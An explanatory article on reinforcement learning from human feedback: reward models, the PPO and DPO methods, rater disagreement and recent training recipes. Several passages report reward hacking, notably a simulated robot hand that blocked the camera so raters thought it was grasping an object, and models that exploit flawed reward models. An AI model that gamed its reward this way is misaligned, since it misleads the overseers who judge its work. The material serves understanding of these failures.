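# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether raters' judgements track truth

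## How a language model is trained, and where human ratings come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In outline, RLHF for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has three steps. People called raters read pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their picks. Training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method became famous in 2022, when OpenAI named it as the technique behind ChatGPT. Because the training aims at raters' approval, the finished model's truthfulness depends partly on whether raters prefer true answers.

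### A model that continues text

RLHF comes late in the making of a language model. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, at every point in a huge body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says this text usually amounts to anywhere from 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and documents. The model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

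To predict text well, a model generally has to pick up facts, such as who was the American president in 2006. But a model trained only to predict text doesn't present those facts as an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had been through pretraining only. It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then drifted into what looks like text from an online almanac, including an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built with further training, produced two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

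Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's commercial model at the time. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back more phrases of the same kind. This is a reasonable prediction, because on the web such a line could easily belong to a list of essay questions, where the most likely next line is another question. But the model was trained to predict the next word, which Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform" in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

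The fix that needs the fewest resources is to train the model to predict better-chosen text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to predict those answers, as it earlier learned to predict web pages. Because every example is a request followed by a reply, the model learns to reply. This takes far less text than pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts all the extra training, including RLHF, at under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and describes the result as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

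Supervised fine-tuning only works if someone can write a good answer. It also trains the model to reproduce that particular answer, token by token, without showing what would make another answer better or worse. Replies that miss the point entirely never appear in the data, so nothing in the data marks them as something to avoid.

### Trying answers and getting a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of an example answer to imitate. Lambert explains the idea with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F by switching a heater on or off. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Moves that lead to points become more likely, and after many rounds the thermostat learns, without being programmed to, to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

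With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room's temperature and a complete answer takes the place of the switch. The model produces an answer, the whole answer receives a single score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training begins with a model that has already been fine-tuned to reply to requests, called the starting model. It doesn't begin with random behaviour, as the thermostat did, because random tokens would almost never score well.

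Some tasks are easy to score by rule. The thermostat's scoring rule fits on one line, and a program can check the answer to a sum. It is harder to write a rule that scores an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. A rule that rewarded short words would give a high score to a string of short nonsense words, and adding a rule against nonsense would require defining nonsense. Yet most people can tell a good explanation for a child from a bad one at a glance.

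Even a much simpler task, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, can be "simple to judge but challenging to specify", as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts it. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula that scored the robot's height, rotation and speed. The formula produced a backflip, but an ugly one. A person got a more graceful flip by picking the better of two video clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour.

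Raters choose between two clips instead of marking each out of ten because people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that described the backflip experiment. It fits everyday experience, since one reader's seven is another's five and the same reader's standards shift over an afternoon, whereas choosing the better of two needs no agreed scale. Comparing is also easier than writing, and people who couldn't compose a good explanation for a child can often spot the better of two.

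### One prompt through the three steps

Lambert uses the moon-landing request to show what raters see. Suppose the starting model gives two answers. The first says that the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969, and that astronauts descended in a spacecraft and collected samples before returning to Earth. The second tells the child that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts landed on the moon, walked around, came home safely and told everyone what they had seen.

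First, a rater compares the two answers and most likely picks the second, because a six-year-old could follow it. Some companies also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of several points, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer won before they train on it. The training data usually doesn't include the rater's reason.

Next, developers build a reward model by taking a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, and altering it to read a prompt with an answer and output one number. They train it on a large collection of comparisons from many prompts and raters, until the answers raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. If raters keep preferring plain words when the prompt mentions a child, the reward model can learn that pattern without an explicit rule and apply it to a prompt no rater has seen, such as a request to explain volcanoes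 to a child. It can also learn patterns unrelated to the raters' reasons for choosing.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training nudges the model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Then the cycle repeats. In the basic recipe, no person reads the answers during this step. The reward model is there to save that work, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning one cut the human judgement they needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates the raters and its scores become less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

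Both answers about the moon in the first step were true, so the rater's choice gave information about tone and reading age but not about facts. The second answer would still have won if the first had put the landing in 1968. If the second had contained a small error that the rater missed, it would probably still have won, and the reward model would have been trained on an answer with an error as an example of good work. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. Even when every answer is wrong, the data can be useful, because a less wrong answer is worth preferring. But the record of the choice doesn't show whether the chosen answer was correct or just nicer to read.

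### Robots first

The method comes from work on robots and video games. In 2017, before language models were the centre of attention, Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. An earlier system called TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had learned a reward from people in much simpler settings. Christiano and his colleagues scaled the idea up to simulated robots with dozens of changing variables and Atari games played from the raw screen.

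Their system ran three processes at the same time. A simulated robot moved about, at first at random. Every so often the system sent a rater two clips of the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the rater marked the left one as better, the right one as better, a tie, or impossible to judge. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the robot trained on that reward while the system kept sending raters new clips. The raters, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, typically took three to five seconds per pair. Their instructions for the robot tasks were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to decide only on events they witnessed.

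Most of these tasks already had a scoring formula, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used to measure its progress. They could therefore check what the system had learned from the raters' choices against the real goal, which is seldom possible with a chatbot. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true formula. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as an artificial one generated from the formula. On one task, a four-legged walker, the human comparisons did clearly better, apparently because it helped that the raters had instructions to favour a robot that was standing upright.

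These results are good for human judgement, but each curve for human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the rating on two of the eight robot tasks. The system did less well on the Atari games. In Qbert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. Human choices worked nearly as well as the true scores where people could see at once whether things were going well, but the Qbert result suggests that they may be less reliable where people can't.

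Two failures from this project went beyond slow learning, and one of them was in the game of Pong. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the work, attributes this to a reward model that overestimated the reward in situations where it had no feedback. The learned score therefore no longer matched what a rater would say. The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, because anyone who watches that rally can see that nobody is scoring.

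The other failure OpenAI described in its post involved a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched clips from a camera and chose the ones that looked more like grasping. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in such a case, raters who see a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene can't tell whether the hand has reached the object or is merely blocking the view of it.

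The robot could have come to do this without any plan to deceive. Some of its early, more or less random movements presumably brought the hand across the object on the screen. Raters reasonably preferred those clips, given what they saw. The reward model learned to score such images highly, and training made the movements behind them more common. Covering an object is also easier than grasping it, so the system was likely to find that way of earning approval first.

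More comparisons of the same kind would have made the problem worse. The reward model had correctly learned that raters approved of that picture. Christiano's team had allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, and random errors average out as the number of comparisons grows. But the hand's success depended on a mistake that everyone viewing the scene from that camera would make in the same direction. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth.

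The post does not report how often the hand did this, and one simulated robot is thin evidence about anything else. Still, the fix worked because the researchers knew where the hand really was and could make depth visible to the raters. A rater who compares two confident explanations of a drug interaction, or of a clause in a lease, may have no such aid. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that its algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". What happens when a language model trained on the same principle gives an answer that looks right but is wrong?

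## How comparisons between answers become a training signal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the moon with the naked eye, and the model generates two answers. The first is an unqualified yes, with a line about the wall's builders. The second is that this is probably a myth, because the wall is long but only a few metres wide. The second answer is right. A hundred raters compare the two, and 60 pick the first. In an idealised version of RLHF, we can calculate exactly how these choices change the model.

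### From choices to scores

The reward model has to turn wins and losses into scores, and most developers do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters pick A three times in four. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, replaces each strength with e raised to the power of a score r, because a neural network naturally outputs numbers that can be negative. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

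$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 7 means nothing until there is another answer to the same prompt to set beside it.

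Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature. It assumes, for example, that if raters prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 2, and B to C at the same odds, they must prefer A to C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. Real raters might instead prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three of those preferences. This could happen if A beats B on clarity, B beats C on detail and C beats A on accuracy.

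To find the scores, developers look for the ones that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the probability of the choice the rater made is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). For a whole dataset, these probabilities multiply together into a very small number, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then flip the sign, because training software minimises. Averaged over all the comparisons, this is the reward model's loss:

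$$L = -\,\text{average of } \ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the training loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is two points behind. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, and the strength of the push equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. A pair already in the right order by three points therefore gets about a tenth of the push a tied pair gets.

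With only one comparison, this training would widen the gap forever, since a wider gap always lowers the loss. This is one reason to limit training. Lambert notes that developers typically go through the comparisons only once, so that the reward model doesn't fit them too closely.

When raters split, the gap settles at a definite size. Call the confident answer's lead d. With 60 raters pulling one way and 40 the other, the average loss is

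$$-0.6\,\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\,\ln\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6. Solving for d gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the wrong answer about the wall ends up scoring about 0.41 higher than the right one.

In general, the learned gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the average of these log-odds to measure how strongly raters' choices bias a reward model towards agreeing with users. More data doesn't shrink the gap. If 10,000 people compared the two answers and 6,000 preferred the wrong one, the gap would still be 0.41, but with less uncertainty. The 100 choices don't have to be about the same pair. If each pair has a single rater, but confident wrong answers win 60% of similar pairs, a reward model that treats those pairs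 alike will learn roughly the same gap.

### From scores to a changed model

The simplest goal for the next step would be to make the average score as high as possible. A model that achieved this would give the single top-scoring answer to each prompt every time, even if that answer scored well only because of a flaw in the reward model. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model guards against this. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability that the model in training gives it. Training then tries to maximise

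$$\text{average of } r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where the average is over the answers that the model in training gives, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

To calculate the divergence, we divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's answers. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, a shift to 60:40 is a divergence of 0.02, a shift to 90:10 is 0.37, and dropping one answer altogether is 0.69. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities haven't changed, and it is infinite if the new model sometimes gives an answer that the starting model never would.

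The optimisation strength β controls how much training penalises the model for diverging from its starting point. The penalty is divided by β, so one unit of divergence subtracts one point from the score at β = 1 but only a tenth of a point at β = 10, and training therefore takes the model further at the higher value. Many papers define β the other way round. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the penalty by β, so a large β keeps the model close to where it began. They also point out that the penalty preserves variety, where the model might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers.

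The best possible p has an exact formula, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Multiplying the whole objective by β doesn't change which p is best, and it lets both terms fit inside one average over the new model's answers:

$$\text{average of } \ln \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{p(y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the answer's starting probability multiplied by exp(β × reward). These products don't add up to 1 across all answers, so divide each by their total, Z, to get a proper set of probabilities:

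$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

With this substitution, the objective becomes ln Z − KL(p‖p\*). Z doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*, so the objective is highest there.

So ideal RLHF only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies Z and every answer's weight by the same factor. It therefore doesn't matter that comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

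Suppose the starting model gives each of the two answers about the wall half the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by e^0.41, or about 1.5. The wrong answer's probability rises from 50% to 60%, which is the raters' own split, and a larger β would raise it further. If the model had instead started by giving the right answer 90% of the time, the same training would lower that to about 86%.

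### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because Z is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers that are 100 tokens long. Developers therefore need a way to approximate p\* without calculating Z.

The classic choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF it repeats four steps:

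1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts (1/β) × ln(p/p₀), that answer's contribution to the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. The amount by which the real result beats or misses this estimate is called the advantage.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, usually in several passes over the same batch.

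Updating a model several times on the same batch can change it too much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability before the update, and removes any benefit from moving that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training with that band averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the robot ended up far worse than random. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the band approximates a strict limit on each update without the heavier calculations that an earlier method needed.

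The band limits how much a single update can change the model, but many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the KL penalty measures the total distance from the starting model. Even with both, PPO approximates p\* only when it runs for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to keep generating new answers throughout training.

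Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids most of this cost by running the formula for p\* backwards. If the scores determine the best model, then the best model also reveals the scores:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$$

Z is still in there, and nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

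$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p^*(A)}{p_0(A)} - \ln\frac{p^*(B)}{p_0(B)}\right]$$

DPO replaces the scores in the reward model's loss with the right-hand side, using the model being trained in place of p\*. The loss then depends only on the language model, so developers can train it directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, a value function or newly generated answers. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher.

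For the two answers about the wall, the DPO loss is lowest when the implied gap is 0.41. At β = 1, that again multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. DPO removes one source of error by not using a reward model, but the language model still learns the raters' mistake.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Rafailov's team used models with at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about which method works better at scale. DPO and PPO share a target only if the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the models can fit the data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, judge that a separate reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the formula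 fits badly, and that DPO is most attractive when the language model can represent the raters' preferences well by itself.

Best-of-N selection does not train the language model further. The language model writes N answers to the user's question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the starting model's answers. If u is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × u^(N−1), if there are no ties. With N = 10, an answer that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes almost four times as likely, while one with a median score becomes about fifty times less likely.

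Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.41 has the same effect as a lead of 4. If the model gives the two answers about the wall equally often, then even with N = 2 the user gets the wrong one three times in four. The method takes a lot of computation, because every question needs N answers. Rafailov's team tried up to 128 answers per prompt in their dialogue test, where the gains levelled off, and called the method impractical even for moderate N.

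### What a comparison leaves out

PPO, DPO and best-of-N all depend on the same kind of record: a prompt, two answers and which one won. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied with just "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4's answer, which won, named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update and recommended checking a recent source.

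That answer was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious than the other. As with the two answers about the moon landing, the record does not show which of these differences led the person to choose it, or whether the person knew who the president was.

In the simplified reward model that Liu and colleagues analyse, an answer's score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). The loss depends only on how the two answers' features differ, so training on the South African pair alone could credit length as much as correctness. Other pairs can correct this, such as those where a short right answer beats a long wrong one. But if the right answers in a dataset are nearly always the longer ones, further training on it will not distinguish length from correctness.

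Even a reward model that separated these qualities would have to combine them, because it outputs one number. If correctness is worth 1 point, a confident tone 0.9 and extra detail 0.51, a brief, hedged, correct answer scores 1 and a confident, detailed, wrong one scores 1.41. The gap is 0.41, the same as in the Great Wall example, so training from that point on would be identical, even though these raters do value correctness and may simply have valued the other two qualities more in combination. Lambert's RLHF Book describes preference training as largely about style and mentions length bias as one of its unexpected difficulties.

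Rafailov's team used GPT-4 as an AI judge, in place of human raters, to compare summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO. When asked which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 picked DPO's 47% of the time. With this question, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team also asked it to consider which was more concise. DPO's share rose to 54%, closer to the 58% that human judges gave it. Changing the question changed the overall winner, but a list of winners wouldn't show which question was asked.

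A plain comparison also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Meta tried to account for this in Llama 2 by requiring a bigger score gap when a rater had marked one answer as much better. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

### When raters disagree

A 60:40 split can have different causes. All 100 raters might be unsure about the wall, each with a 60% chance of picking the confident answer. Or 60 might firmly believe the myth while 40 know it is false. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a single shared preference with noise, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 either way. Splits like this are common when answers are close in quality. In a human study of the DPO and PPO summaries, Rafailov's team found that two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

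Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters want different things, the single score ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, given unlimited data with all pairs compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers, across all raters. This can be quite different from how much good the answer does on average.

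Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 users in 100 lose one unit of benefit from the information and the other 20 gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 9.2 units on average. But users prefer the answer without it 80 to 20, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 lower, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

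The same arithmetic applies to factual errors. If 20 raters vote against a medical answer because they notice a dangerous mistake, and 80 miss the mistake and prefer the answer for its bedside manner, that answer gains a lead of 1.39. How dangerous the 20 think the mistake is has no effect, because each rater has one vote.

Siththaranjan and his co-authors also proved that the learned scores still rank answers by their average benefit if the disagreement amounts to well-behaved random noise of the same kind for every answer. Occasional lapses of attention could plausibly fit that description, but a mistake that most raters make about one particular answer does not. They also showed that, in general, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

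Raters can also disagree because they had different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the two combined, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 25% for the combined model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two ordinary answers. The combined model was trained without information about which instruction each rater had followed, so its scores were a compromise between the two.

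A reward model can give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The same team trained one whose ranges were wide where the comparisons conflicted, and then judged answers by the bottom of their range. This reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. These figures describe only which answers the reward models favoured, since the team didn't train a chatbot with them. For a factual question like the one about the wall, a wide range would show developers that raters were split, but they would still have to find out which side was right.

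## Whether RLHF is still the last step of training

In 2022, developers trained chatbots with pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF, and descriptions of the process usually still give that order. Since then, developers have added stages before and after RLHF, or replaced it, and much of the reinforcement learning now relies on automatic checks of the answer. Of four models whose developers published training recipes in 2026, two use RLHF as the last stage, one mixes RLHF with automatic checks, and one doesn't use RLHF.

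### InstructGPT

The three-step recipe became famous with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) produced the starting model by fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts for which raters had written good answers. Raters then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. This saved effort, because ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. In the last step, PPO trained the model on another 31,000 prompts.

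Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same answer could appear in eight comparisons. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt in one update solved this. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in more training on pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance.

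OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It chose them by four criteria:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often they agreed with the researchers about which answers were better
- how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge

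The rough cut-off was 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7. The researchers did not separately test factual knowledge, though they generally told raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Nineteen raters answered a survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nearly 90% had a degree, but none had a doctorate.

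Two raters judging the same answers agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI got only one rater's judgement for most comparisons, so no second rater could catch mistakes.

While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that using the reversed order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later. The reward model therefore learned from choices in which a rater who spotted an error and followed the instructions might still have picked the less accurate answer because it was more helpful.

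In the final evaluation, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data and had not gone through the screening, had similar preferences. The reward model also generalized fairly well to new raters, predicting their choices 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the raters whose choices it was trained on.

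The truthfulness results also favour RLHF. One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results section describes the improvements more cautiously, as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The other test used tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

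Both comparisons are with a model that had neither fine-tuning nor RLHF, so some of the gain may come from the answers raters wrote rather than the choices they made. Still, training based largely on approval produced a more truthful model, even though the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. This result counts against the view that training on approval must make a model less truthful.

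Some of the remaining errors show how the data shaped the model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including one from unnamed experts about helping the brain out of its altered state, before stating that no hard evidence supported any of them. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained a false premise. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to their instructions to reward humility about what one knows, which may have led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to pick up that preference.

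Factual questions were also a small part of what raters judged. Writing tasks and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts used for the reward model, while open questions, such as who built the Statue of Liberty, made up 12%. A rater's preference is about as good a standard as there is for a short story about a bear at the beach, but it is a weaker standard for a question that has a correct answer.

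### How the order changed

Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers could repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers, although most of their own comparisons involved the starting model. Meta made this repetition a regular part of training Llama 2 (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in batches as it trained five successive versions of the chat model.

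Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of post-training, each with fine-tuning followed by DPO. In each round, a reward model trained on raters' preferences picked the best of several candidate answers to use as fine-tuning data, much as in best-of-N selection. Raters' preferences therefore influenced the fine-tuning as well as DPO, which made the two steps harder to separate.

The Allen Institute for AI changed the last step of training with Tülu 3 (2024), the assistant that answered the question about the American president in 2006. After fine-tuning and DPO, it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known one. This step used neither raters nor a model of their preferences, and even the comparisons for DPO came mainly from an AI judge.

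DeepSeek relied mainly on automatic checks to train R1 (2025), a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. After a little fine-tuning, DeepSeek ran extensive reinforcement learning on maths, code and logic problems. It then fine-tuned the model again on the best of the reasoning this produced, together with ordinary writing and question answering. It finished with a general stage of reinforcement learning, in which rules scored the reasoning problems and reward models trained on preferences scored the open-ended requests. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

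Other developers stopped putting one model through a single sequence of training stages. For GLM-4.5 (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained separate specialist models for reasoning, tool use and general chat, then trained one model to reproduce their outputs, a technique called distillation. With this approach, RLHF can be the last step for a chat specialist, while the finished model picks up raters' preferences only by imitating that specialist. It is therefore hard to infer from the last step how much human judgement went into the finished model.

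### Four recipes from 2026

ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model from Zyphra, still ends its training with a short phase of RLHF. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,480 steps of training on puzzles, maths and code with automatic checks, followed by 384 steps on chat, style and following instructions. This last phase begins with 80,000 prompts from two public collections of human preference data, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference. A reward model scores the answers, but the report doesn't name it or identify the people whose preferences it learned.

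Later in the same phase, the model practises on prompts with explicit instructions, and a program first checks whether each answer followed them. An answer that didn't gets zero reward, however well it reads, and the reward model scores the rest. The program doesn't check whether the answer is accurate. If a user asks for three causes of the First World War in under 100 words, the program can count the words and the causes, but the reward model has to judge the history.

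The model generates 16 answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's separate value function. In the last phase, training also divides the difference by the spread of scores within the group. A lead of 0.41 can then count for as much as a lead of 4 if the other scores are close enough together.

Zyphra also dropped the KL penalty from the reward throughout reinforcement learning. In tests, answers had kept getting longer without getting better, and the researchers traced this to how they estimated the penalty when parts of a long answer came from older versions of the model. They still limited how much each update could change the model, but no term in the reward discouraged drift from the starting model over many updates. The last phase was short and used small updates, which presumably helped limit that drift.

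Zyphra measured its headline maths competition scores before this phase, because the phase was meant to improve chat, not maths. Those scores therefore can't show whether RLHF made the model less accurate.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The team took the pretrained version of GLM-4.5-Air through eight stages of training, starting with fine-tuning, then reasoning, coding, following instructions and three kinds of tool use, and ending with RLHF. They relied on public data and open-source components and commissioned no new human ratings.

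In InstructGPT, RLHF came last because it was the only reinforcement learning stage. Chang and colleagues put it last because they trust its reward least. They order the stages mainly by how easily a model could game the reward, so that the riskiest reward has the least time to do damage. The instruction-following stage comes early even though an AI judge with a list of criteria scores it, rather than a program, because the model already follows instructions fairly well and has little room to fool the judge. It has much more room when the judge is rating the overall quality of an open-ended answer.

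When RLHF comes last, it can undo gains from earlier stages, because each stage changes the same model. The published scores allow a rough check of this, since the last two versions of the model differ only by RLHF. On Arena-Hard v2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's, RLHF raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores did not improve on three tests of tool-assisted search with checkable answers. One stayed at 51.1%, another went from 37.2% to 37.1%, and the third fell from 54.0% to 51.4%.

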